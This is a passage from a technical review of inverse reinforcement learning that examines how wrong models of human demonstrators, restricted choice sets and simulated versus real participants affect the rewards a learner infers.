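| Adds impossible options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds impossible options | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

Their advice is based on the small benefit in the second row and the large loss in the last, which a learner can avoid by leaving nothing out. But when a joystick blocks the motion a person wants, the person can't produce the best option, so the second row doesn't apply. Adding impossible options then leads to a loss of 0.23, compared with 0.04 for leaving out some real options and adding none. These averages only weakly support Jonnavittula and Losey's recommendation, because each comes from 24 runs and the results varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

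The two papers also differ on how impossible options affect the learner's confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that adding them tended to make the learner less confident, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey prove that it makes the learner overconfident. Both can happen in the coffee example, depending on how many options the learner adds. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, which rules out the intermediate beliefs that a Boltzmann learner can hold.

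The large loss in the last row shows the risk of assuming a small choice set with the wrong options. If every alternative the learner considers is better than what the person did, the learner infers that the person wanted the worst outcome. A small set is safer only if the person could have produced everything in it.

Waiting for people to reveal their options takes too long, because people try to do well and so rarely demonstrate the worse ones. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a person who can either tilt the cup or turn it over, with a $\beta$ of 5, has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method instead generates alternatives by modifying the person's demonstration, either adding small random errors, using fewer joystick inputs, or changing the inputs less often. These alternatives usually spill more coffee than the real demonstration, so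 the learner infers that the person was trying not to spill.

They tested this with ten students, who used a simple joystick to guide a robot arm through three tasks, including carrying the coffee. The method estimated the true reward more accurately than Bayesian IRL, which assumed the students could have produced any motion. The robot also behaved better as a result. However, the researchers designed each task so that people couldn't demonstrate what they wanted, which favours a method that allows for imperfect demonstrations.

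The method could mislead the learner about a skilled person. Suppose someone with perfect control of the cup wants to pour exactly 75% of the coffee into another cup, and each quarter too much or too little lowers their reward by 1. With the full choice set, a single demonstration favours this goal by 16 to 1 over the goal of keeping the coffee. If the choice set includes only pouring out 75% or 100%, the learner assigns the two goals equal probability.

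The learner can calculate some of the limits from the equipment's design. For example, *FeasibleCap* uses a model of the robot to check which motions the robot can perform. Limits caused by lack of skill are harder to estimate because they change with practice, so a choice set that is right for a person's first demonstration with a joystick may be too small for their twentieth.

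## How far a wrong model of the demonstrator distorts the learned reward

A learner can correct for some human errors, but no model of a person will be exact. Hong and colleagues proved that a slightly wrong model can produce either a slightly wrong reward or a badly wrong one, depending on what the learner may assume.

They measure how wrong a model is by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour:

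$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the person's real probability of each action and $\tilde\pi$ is the learner's prediction. The divergence is zero if the two agree and grows when $\tilde\pi$ assigns low probability to actions the person often takes.

### A tiny misfit that reverses the answer

The pessimistic result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to push a lever. Take any record of actions and any limit on the divergence, however small. There is a possible person who stays within that limit for every state and every reward, but whose true reward parameters are at least half the width of the whole range away from the inferred ones. (The paper prints a bound twice as large on the squared error, which is impossible if the inferred value lies in the middle of the range.)

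In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. They prefer low numbers if a parameter $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner sees them pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But their $\theta$ might be near 0, with a quirk that makes them about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number extremely close to 1. If the quirk covers only the last half-trillionth of the scale, they pick a number there about three times in 10,000 and otherwise behave as predicted. The learner then infers the opposite of their actual preference, even though the divergence between the model and their behavior is below 0.01.

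Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect the exact action recorded, and in a longer record it would have to affect every action. The person would also almost never produce the record that misleads the learner.

### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Their optimistic result limits the average squared error in the reward parameters:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]$$

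The average on the right covers only the states the person visits, under their true reward. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit to the person's actions worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. The theorem requires $c > 0$, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a nine-square grid where this fails, because moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

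The tile game illustrates the bound. The player believes that a jump succeeds 90% of the time, when it actually succeeds 50% of the time, and so jumps on 59% of turns. A learner that had the true reward but assumed the player's beliefs were accurate would predict jumps on 44% of turns. The divergence between these two jump rates is 0.045. If the learner knows that the far tile is worth between 0 and 4, $c$ is 0.049 and the squared error can be at most 1.8. The learner estimates the tile's value as 2.7, but the true value is 1.5, so the squared error is 1.44, which is close to the bound.

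The bound is much less useful for a consistent player. With $\beta = 10$, it rises above 4,000, although the squared error on this scale cannot exceed 16. This happens because a consistent player makes nearly the same choices over much of the range, which brings $c$ close to zero.

For people with false beliefs about the dynamics, there is also a bound on the divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right] \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\Delta_P$$

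$|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. $\Delta_P$ is the largest sum, for any action, of the differences between the believed and assumed probabilities of its outcomes. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the coefficient of $\Delta_P$ is 800. The error in the reward has a further factor of $2/c$.

The factor of 800 makes the guarantee very loose. With these settings, two actions' values can differ by at most 20, so the divergence cannot exceed about 21. The bound exceeds that once the person misjudges a single probability by more than about 1.3 percentage points. A similar bound for short-sighted people is 40 if the person's discount factor is 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9.

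### Tests with simulated and cloned demonstrators

Much of the case for optimism rests on experiments, because the theory guarantees so little. Hong and colleagues built three grid worlds with a distant goal worth 3, a closer stopping point worth 1, and lava that traps anyone who enters it. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when they should have stopped at the closer point. Others were short-sighted and stopped there even when the goal was the better choice. The learner assumed neither bias and had to infer the goal's value.

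In all three grids, the reward error grew at most linearly with the divergence. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.98, the factor in the dynamics bound would be 75,000, so the errors were far smaller than that bound allows. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did. The same mistake about slipping changed behaviour more in one grid than in the others, and the reward error was also larger there.

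The same pattern appeared in a version of Lunar Lander where the learner had to infer where the landing pad was. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the spacecraft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played a simpler version, and the researchers trained one policy to imitate all of them. This policy often crashed before it had moved far enough sideways, apparently because people didn't allow for gravity. The researchers used the imitation policy as the demonstrator and gave the learner a series of models of it, starting with a near-optimal pilot and mixing in more and more of the imitation policy. The error in the learned reward fell steadily as the models got closer to the imitation policy.

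This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Each model in the series added part of the right answer to the previous one, whereas a researcher who adds a new bias to a model may improve it in one place and make it worse in another. Pooling ten people also removes the differences between them. A real learner would watch one pilot, who might misjudge gravity more or less than average.

### What the optimistic result takes for granted

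Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the person's behaviour best. They call this assumption strong, but treat it as separate from the problem of a wrong model. Their experiments satisfy it easily, since each has only one unknown number.

The two problems are hard to separate. In the open corridor, the original reward and the altered one predict the same behaviour, so switching between them doesn't change the fit. That makes $c$ zero and the bound infinite. A learner that has to infer a separate reward for every state and action will always face this problem in a single environment.

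Skalse and Abate object that most real cases violate the assumption, and they also object to measuring error by squared distance. By that measure, a reward that puts tea ahead of coffee by 0.01 is very close to one that puts coffee ahead by 0.01, although the two lead to opposite choices. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing any choice.

One advantage of squared distance is that it doesn't depend on where a robot will use the reward. Hong and colleagues point out that a test environment can be built to magnify any small disagreement between the learned reward and the true one, so no bound on the robot's performance could cover every environment.

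### When a bias reveals a preference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one, provided the learner knows the bias.

They modeled eight biases as changes to the formula for an action's value. To model the illusion of control, for instance, they raised each outcome's probability to a power and rescaled the results so they sum to 1. Squaring turns a 70% chance of success into 84%. Other changes make the simulated person optimistic, averse to losses, short-sighted or interested only in the best moment of an experience.

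Their clearest example is a driver who wants to merge into the next lane, between two slower cars. The learner knows how far ahead the driver plans and considers four possible weights the driver might place on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the merge reveals almost nothing about it. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges normally if the weight is low, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front if it is high.

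Chan and colleagues score the learner by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the true reward. The last column shows the average score converted back into a probability.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% (no better than guessing) |

A grid world gave a similar result. A far-sighted person always walked around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, but a person who planned only five steps ahead took the smaller one if it had any value. So only the short-sighted person's route showed whether the smaller reward had value.

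Chan and colleagues compared eight biases with perfect rationality in 20 randomly generated tasks with 64 possible reward functions. At its most helpful strength, every bias improved on perfect rationality except the one based on how people weigh gains and losses. This shows that biases can help, but not that they usually do. Optimism helped most, followed by the formula for the illusion of control, though at a setting where the person believes outcomes are *more* random than they are.

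Even ordinary noise can reveal how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Someone who always takes the better of two options reveals only which one they prefer, but a Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the more they prefer it. But the proof assumes that the learner knows the exact frequencies. With $\beta = 1$, differences of 5 and 6 in value produce frequencies of 99.3% and 99.8%, which would take a great many choices to tell apart.

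### The cost of treating a bias as noise

All of this depends on the learner knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues replaced the right model with a Boltzmann model, the learner's reward estimates worsened by far more than they had differed from one bias to another. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations and keep its starting beliefs. In the grid world, a Boltzmann learner that watched the short-sighted person walk to the smaller reward would infer that the smaller reward was worth nearly as much as the larger one.

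Demonstrations can make the learner's estimate worse, as they do with the coffee-lover who thinks the machines have swapped places. With no demonstrations, the learner puts the probability that this person prefers coffee at 50%, for a log loss of 0.69. After a typical set of ten trips, it is almost certain that the person doesn't prefer coffee, and the log loss is 16.

Some of that damage comes from overconfidence. A learner that assumed a $\beta$ of 0.1 would still favour tea after the same ten trips, but it would give coffee a 17% probability, for a log loss of 1.8. Chan and colleagues used a fixed $\beta$ of 10. Ghosal and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to each person's behaviour and inferred better rewards, even from some people with systematic biases. The comparison with $\beta = 10$ may therefore exaggerate the harm a well-fitted Boltzmann model would do.

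A learner may not need to know the demonstrator's exact bias. In many of the simulations, assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength worked much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. This was true even when the learner confused two forms of short-sightedness, discounting future rewards steeply and planning only a limited number of steps ahead. But each simulated demonstrator had only one bias, whereas real people combine several. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly, but acknowledge that this would need studies with real people.

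### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Simulations can cover only the biases someone thought to include. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead worked out every way each standard model of the demonstrator can be wrong while the learned reward still meets a standard of success. They assume unlimited data and use two such standards. The weaker requires that the same behaviour be best under the learned and true rewards in the environment where the learner watched the person, and the stronger requires that the two rewards also rank all other behaviour the same way.

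| What the learner assumes | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts perfectly | None | None |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| The person maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

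The Boltzmann model tolerates a lot of noise. A demonstrator in the corridor could choose correctly 60% of the time in one state and 95% in another, for any reason, and the learner would still identify the best action in both.

In unfamiliar environments, many errors are more common than the best action. The player in the tile game usually jumps although walking is better, and the short-sighted person at the fork usually takes the near path although the far one is better. The learner infers that these mistakes are the best actions because they are frequent.

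The two kitchens fall between the standards because the learner knows what the person prefers in each kitchen, but not how much the person values a dry floor compared with tea.

Even the weaker guarantee doesn't hold when the environment's dynamics change. Skalse and Abate show that a reward learned in one environment with any of the standard demonstrator models isn't guaranteed to produce good behaviour in every other environment. This is true even when the model is correct, because data from one environment leaves too much of the reward undetermined.

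### Small errors in the discount or the dynamics

None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought small errors of this kind would probably do little harm. In 2024, they found that they couldn't guarantee the harm would be small.

The later analysis measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all behaviour in the same order, to 1, when they rank it in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The analysis proves that any mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can leave the learned reward about as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be.

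Suppose two people can go straight to a goal worth 1 or take a detour. Anna gets nothing from the detour. Ben loses 180 on its first step and gains 200 on its second. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the detour is worth $-180 + 0.9 \times 200 = 0$ to Ben as well, and both go straight to the goal. With a factor of 0.91, the detour would be worth $-180 + 0.91 \times 200 = 2$ to Ben, so he should take it, while Anna should still go straight to the goal. A learner that assumes 0.91 sees the same behaviour from both and can infer only one reward, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

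A slippery floor has the same effect. Suppose a step to the right is equally likely to move the person straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives 2 for a diagonal movement to the right and −1 for a straight one, with the signs reversed for movements to the left. Both rewards average 1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left. On a floor where nobody slips, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

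Ben is a strange person, though, because his two large rewards almost cancel out and each is more than a hundred times the value of the goal. If the learner's discount factor were off by only 0.001, the rewards would have to be about ten times larger to cause the same mistake. A learner that began by treating such rewards as very unlikely would rarely make this mistake.

Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as worst-case, meaning that one pair like Anna and Ben is enough to rule out a guarantee. They note that restricting the possible rewards might remove such pairs, for example if the learner considers only simple reward functions and the true one is simple too. A wrong discount factor needn't matter if only one step in the environment can carry a reward. But it is hard to be sure that the restricted set includes the true reward.

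This explains how the same kind of false belief can have a bounded effect in Hong and colleagues' work and an unbounded one in Skalse and Abate's. Rewards have no way to cancel out when only one number is unknown, such as the position of a landing pad, but they have many ways when every possible step has its own free number. A designer who can describe what people might want in a few numbers has good reason to expect a bounded effect, as long as that description includes everything the person cares about.

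### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the mistakes

The obvious remedy is to learn a person's biases from the same demonstrations as their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work without further assumptions. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. A person who always walks to the tea machine could be any of the following:

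| What the person wants | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | They pick the best action | Walk to the tea |
| To avoid tea | They pick the worst action | Walk to the tea |
| Nothing in particular | They always walk to the tea | Walk to the tea |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that the person hates tea and plans backwards is about as simple as the explanation that they like it. The explanation that the person has no preferences needs little more than a description of their behaviour.

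They also argue that the realistic explanation is more complicated than these absurd ones, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and the result about reversed rewards doesn't rely on it.

More environments don't necessarily help, because someone who always picks the worst action would do so in every maze. But a new wall can resolve the ambiguity at square 4.

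A robot that makes no assumption about how people plan could do very badly. Whatever it does, some reward that fits the evidence makes its behaviour at least half as bad as the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation could supply them.

In practice, every IRL method makes an assumption about the demonstrator. The Boltzmann model assumes that people pick better actions more often than worse ones, which excludes the backwards planner. When Reddy and colleagues measured false beliefs with tasks whose rewards they knew, they assumed that people were pursuing the assigned goal. The proof shows that the learned reward depends on such assumptions, which may still be reasonable.

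### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Both of their methods train a neural network to imitate the person's planning, then look for the reward that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. One method trains the network on tasks with known rewards. The other has no known rewards and instead keeps the network close to an optimal planner.

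With simulated biases in a simple environment, the methods for learning biases did only slightly better than standard IRL. According to Chan and colleagues, Shah and colleagues attributed the small gain to the neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact calculation. A learned planner therefore adds its own errors to the ones it is meant to correct. For Hong and colleagues, the main lesson is that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge of them.

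More recent methods still need that knowledge. *Supervised Reward Inference* depends on examples of the same kinds of mistakes, and the guarantee from Villin and colleagues generally doesn't cover people who act well in some environments and badly in others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* frames the practical question as how much of the model's error researchers must remove before they can trust the inferred reward.

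### When the errors change with the environment

Most of these results concern a single environment, or a person whose bias is the same in every environment. A learner that moves people between familiar and unfamiliar environments can't assume that either condition holds.

Suppose the tile game has two versions. Jumps succeed 90% of the time in the familiar version, and the player knows this. They succeed 50% of the time in the unfamiliar version, but the player still expects 90%. With $\beta = 1$, the player jumps 59% of the time in both. The learner correctly infers that the far tile is worth 1.5 from the familiar version alone, but infers 2.7 from the unfamiliar version alone. With equal amounts of data from both, its best single estimate is 1.79.

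The bound from Hong and colleagues still applies, because it requires only the average divergence between the person and the model across everything the person does. The familiar version halves that average, so the limit on the squared error falls from 1.8 to 0.9. The actual error is much smaller, at 0.09. A designer who makes the environment more informative raises $c$, which lowers the limit, but if the person also behaves less like the model there, the divergence rises too. The limit then falls only if $c$ grows by a larger factor than the divergence.

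Using more environments makes the optimistic assumption that one reward fits best easier to defend, since it removes ambiguities like the one at square 4, but it makes the assumption that the model is nearly right harder to defend. Chan and colleagues found that an approximate bias can be good enough, but it is an open question whether this holds when the strength of the bias varies. A person might plan seven steps ahead at home and three in a strange maze. The simulations gave the learner one wrong strength for all its data, not one that was right in some environments and wrong in others.

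The proof by Armstrong and Mindermann is a bigger problem if the planner can change from place to place. Someone who chooses tea at home and coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen might prefer tea and have misread the labels on the unfamiliar machines. Or they might prefer coffee and choose tea at home out of habit. The learner has to decide which choice reflects the person's preference, and it can't tell from the choices alone.

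Errors that vary can at least expose a wrong model. With data from the unfamiliar tile game alone, a value of 2.7 fits the player's behaviour perfectly, so there is no sign that the model is wrong. With data from both versions, the best estimate is 1.79, which predicts that the player will jump 65% of the time in one version and 47% in the other. The player actually jumps 59% of the time in both. About a hundred choices in each version would usually be enough to reveal this mismatch. It would show that the model was wrong, but not whether the cause was a false belief, a change in $\beta$ or a reward that differed between versions.

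Even this check would miss some errors. If the player always believed that jumps were 1.8 times as likely to succeed as they were, a reward of 2.7 for the far tile would explain their choices in every version of the game. Only a task with a known reward would reveal the learner's mistake.

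## Simulated demonstrators compared with real participants

Simulating the demonstrator is the easiest way to get a task with a known reward. The researcher picks the reward, so they can measure exactly how far the learner's estimate is from it. Most tests of designed environments described so far used simulated demonstrators, which make only the mistakes they are programmed to make.

### How researchers build a simulated demonstrator

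For a small environment, the usual recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a true reward function.
2. Calculate the value of every action under that reward.
3. In each state, draw an action at random using the Boltzmann probabilities.
4. Give the learner the resulting path, but not the reward.

If the learner interprets a simulated demonstrator's path with the same formula that generated it, then with enough data the true reward will always be among those that fit best. Such a test can expose faults in the learner's calculations and show how many demonstrations it needs, but it can't reveal that people don't follow the formula.

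In the tile game, a simulated player built this way uses the real odds of the jump, so the learner correctly infers that the far tile is worth 1.5. The same learner would infer 2.7 from the player who overestimates those odds, but this error would not appear in the simulation.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward function from simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. Its simulated demonstrators follow the Boltzmann formula with a $\beta$ of 10 in grid worlds and 5 in larger tasks, and the learner assumes the same formula. Baur, Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may contain systematic biases that their synthetic feedback lacks.

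They did test some mismatches. In one, the learner still assumed a $\beta$ of 10, but the demonstrators' real $\beta$ was 0.1, so given two options whose values differed by 1, they would pick the better one only 52% of the time. The scores below run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for a nearly optimal one.

| Grid world | Demonstrations only, correct $\beta$ | Demonstrations only, wrong $\beta$ | All four kinds of feedback, correct $\beta$ | All four kinds, wrong $\beta$ for demonstrations |
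|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 80 | 15 | 100 | 38 |
| Sparse | 95 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Trap | 47 | 43 | 95 | 73 |

Some of this damage was unavoidable, because nearly random demonstrations contain little information. But a learner that modeled them as nearly random could have relied on the other feedback. When Baur and colleagues corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops instead, the learner using all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90% of its original score. Corrupting the demonstrations did the most harm, even though the only error was extra noise and none of the simulated demonstrators misjudged the dynamics or planned too few steps ahead.

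The expert in the mazes that ED-BIRL selected was also Boltzmann-rational, and the experts in the related robot tasks were policies trained separately in each environment. No environment was unfamiliar to its demonstrator, because the demonstrator had either solved it exactly or trained in it beforehand. These experiments therefore can't show what a person would do on first seeing an environment.

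### A method tested on simulated users and then on people

*CRED* offers the most direct comparison, although its users choose between paths instead of demonstrating. The method assumes that a path's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as its length and how much of it crosses asphalt. In each candidate environment, it samples sets of weights from its current belief, keeps the ones that differ most, and finds the best path for each. It then looks for the environment and pair of paths with the greatest expected information gain:

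$$\max_{\theta}\;\max_{\xi_A,\,\xi_B}\;\Big(H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\left[H(w \mid I)\right]\Big)$$

Here, $\theta$ describes the environment, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two paths, $w$ is the set of weights, $I$ is the person's answer, and $H$ measures uncertainty. The method predicts the answer with the Boltzmann formula.

The researchers first created ten simulated users with very different weights and tested the method on three tasks. In Lunar Lander, the method could change the wind, and users preferred different landing speeds and sides to approach from. In a tabletop task, it could move the objects that a robot passed over while carrying coffee. In a delivery task, it could change the road surfaces.

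The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between the true and inferred rewards. *CRED* reached 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in the tabletop task and 0.906 in the delivery task. Removing either the environment design or the sampled weights slowed learning or made the inferred reward less accurate.

One comparison method generated paths from its best estimate of the reward, and its accuracy stalled at around 0.6. Another, RR-DR, generated random paths in random environments and selected the most informative pairs as queries. It was less accurate than *CRED* in the first two tasks but competitive in the delivery task. Its paths didn't have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features.

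The researchers then recruited 25 people on a university campus for the tabletop and delivery tasks. Each person tried all three methods in random order and answered six questions per task. The paths appeared as arrows drawn over the scene. The researchers told participants to prefer paths that kept the coffee away from electronics in one task and avoided asphalt roads in the other. The table gives median results.

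| Measure | Designed environments (CRED) | Random paths and environments (RR-DR) | Paths from the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| "It was easy to choose" (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

*CRED*'s advantages were statistically significant, except for its lead over RR-DR in tabletop accuracy. Both methods had a few outliers on that measure, possibly because some participants ignored the instructions.

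Simulation was most misleading in the delivery task. RR-DR performed about as well as *CRED* with simulated users, but clearly worse than *CRED* with people, who found RR-DR's paths harder to interpret. Even when a path wanders and never reaches its destination, a simulated user can read its exact length and amount of asphalt without error, while a person has to estimate both from arrows on a map.

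A method that selects questions by information gain assumes that people can read every pair of paths equally well. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses favour opposite paths, each by a reward of 2. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks the path they prefer 88% of the time, and their answer provides 0.47 of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. If the paths are so confusing that $\beta$ falls to 0.25, the person picks correctly only 62% of the time, and their answer provides 0.04 bits, less than a tenth of the learner's estimate.

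The gap may also exist because the two tests stopped at different stages of learning. People answered only six questions, whereas *CRED* needed around 16 rounds in the simulated delivery task. The paper also reports workload and ease ratings for each method but not for each task, so the ratings don't show that the delivery paths in particular were confusing.

The "true" reward was also less certain with people. The researchers scored the delivery answers against weights that made asphalt 2.5 times as bad as grass. They told participants to avoid asphalt and said that grass might use more energy, but the paper doesn't mention telling them this ratio. A participant who considered grass almost as bad as asphalt would have followed the instructions and still lowered the method's score.

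The study also leaves out most of the errors that affect demonstrators. Participants judged finished paths, so they didn't have to plan a route or predict what a joystick would do. They also didn't have to work out what they wanted. The results therefore support environment design for comparisons, but provide little evidence about how well people would demonstrate in the same environments.

### Simulated partners

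Researchers who train AI agents to cooperate with people have more experience moving from simulation to real users. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained agents to play Overcooked with copies of themselves or with other agents. These agents did very well together, but when paired with a model that mimicked human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed for that model.

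The pattern was weaker in a test with real people, so the results with the human model had overstated the benefit of designing for people. When Carroll and colleagues used a planning algorithm instead, modelling the human helped only if the planner had the same human model that it was playing with. A reward learner has the same advantage when it is tested on a demonstrator that matches its assumptions.

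Tests in simulation can still show which method is best. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with many partners in many kitchens. It outperformed the alternatives when paired with unfamiliar AI partners, with programs trained to copy human play, and with 73 people. The people played in only two kitchens. The new agent had not trained in either, while all but one of the other methods trained in kitchens had trained in both.

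The choice of test conditions also mattered, because testing only under familiar conditions would have made the methods look equally good. In a simpler game where two agents had to meet at the same goal, all the methods did well with familiar partners and goal locations. When both were unfamiliar, the best earlier method scored about half as much as the new one.

### Simulated teachers with built-in errors

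Adding human errors to a simulation can make it more realistic. *B-Pref* (2021) adds them to simulated teachers who compare two clips of a robot's behaviour. A teacher can be noisy, skip a question or give the opposite answer with a fixed probability. A teacher can also be short-sighted, counting a reward $k$ steps before the end of a clip only $\gamma^k$ times as much as one at the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps from the end counts for 35% as much.

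According to *B-Pref*, using real people would be ideal but too slow for evaluating new algorithms, while perfect teachers are unrealistic. Its simulated teachers with built-in errors are a useful compromise, but researchers have to choose the size of each kind of error. For example, a teacher with a fixed chance of giving the wrong answer is no more likely to make a mistake in an unfamiliar environment.

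Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, measured how much it matters whether feedback comes from people or a perfect teacher. They trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run over ten rounds of feedback, in which either online workers or a perfect teacher compared pairs of clips. Fifty workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer. In the table, a score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained directly on the true reward.

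| Task | People, before the last round | Perfect teacher, before the last round | People, after the last round | Perfect teacher, after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Feedback from people and from the perfect teacher was about equally useful until the last round, after which the perfect teacher had a clear advantage. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggled to guide the figure once its behaviour was close to the target. This is a concern for any learning method that relies on increasingly fine comparisons, and here the learner selected pairs on which its estimates of the reward disagreed.

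The perfect teacher wasn't always better. After the first round, when people and the teacher had judged exactly the same clips, the policies trained on human answers scored between 0.05 and 0.18 higher. The later gap may also partly reflect different ideas of the task. The teacher used the same hand-written reward that the researchers used for scoring, while people worked from a written description. (The figure that people trained to walk was actually running.)

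### Demonstrations from people and machines

Comparisons of human and machine-made demonstrations are closer to the problem of IRL. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents with different versions of one family of algorithms. In these algorithms, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns a reward for fooling it. If $D$ is the classifier's probability that an action came from the demonstrator, two common choices for this reward are

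$$\log D - \log(1-D) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log(1-D)$$

The formula from AIRL, the algorithm that ED-AIRL extends, worked best with machine-made demonstrations, but GAIL's worked better with human ones. Letting the classifier see the demonstrator's actions as well as the states usually helped with machine-made demonstrations and hurt with human ones.

Orsini and colleagues note that people pause to think, may act differently in the same state, and decide for themselves when a task is finished. In a door-opening task, people sometimes stopped just before the door was fully open, although the official reward was highest when it was fully open. An agent may therefore be unable to match the human demonstrations exactly. AIRL's formula corresponds to a measure of mismatch with no upper limit, while GAIL's measure has one, which may explain why GAIL works better with these demonstrations.

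The study shows that researchers who tune an algorithm on machine-made demonstrations may choose the wrong version for human ones. However, only two tasks had usable human demonstrations, and the study measured how well agents performed the original tasks, not whether they learned a reward that would work elsewhere, so it doesn't show that ED-AIRL would fail with people.

Making machine demonstrations look more human may not make them as effective for training as human ones. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) generated robot demonstrations with guidance from a language model and kept only the successful ones. Policies trained on them succeeded 56.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. The machine's motions differed noticeably from human motions, so the researchers limited its speed and rotation to human levels. On one group of tasks, this raised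 success from 55.3% to 60.2%, compared with 97.8% for human demonstrations.

Generating demonstrations from human recordings can work much better. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes MimicGen, which adapted about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 across 18 tasks. Policies trained on these did about as well as policies trained on additional human demonstrations. The survey notes that adapted demonstrations keep people's habits as well as their skill, whereas planning algorithms produce smoother and more direct motion.

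Researchers could use the same approach to create more realistic simulated demonstrators, but these demonstrators would make only the mistakes that people made in the original environments.

### What simulation makes possible

One good reason to start with simulation is cost. Metcalf and colleagues needed about 300,000 human judgements to test one learning method on three tasks, whereas their simulated teacher could answer any number of questions for almost nothing. Orsini and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of agents, which would have been impossible if each one had needed new human demonstrations.

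Simulation also lets researchers study one error at a time. A person who takes a strange route may have misread the map, planned too little and slipped on the controls. Baur and colleagues could change only the noise in the demonstrations and measure the effect. Researchers can't isolate one error this way in people, and unless they assign a reward, they have no known reward to compare the result with.

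If a method can't recover the reward from simulated demonstrators who follow its assumptions exactly, the problem is in the method or the data, not in human error. Simulation is therefore a good way to find basic faults before recruiting participants. It is less reliable for choosing between methods that work, since the pedagogic robot outperformed the literal one with simulated teachers but not with human teachers.

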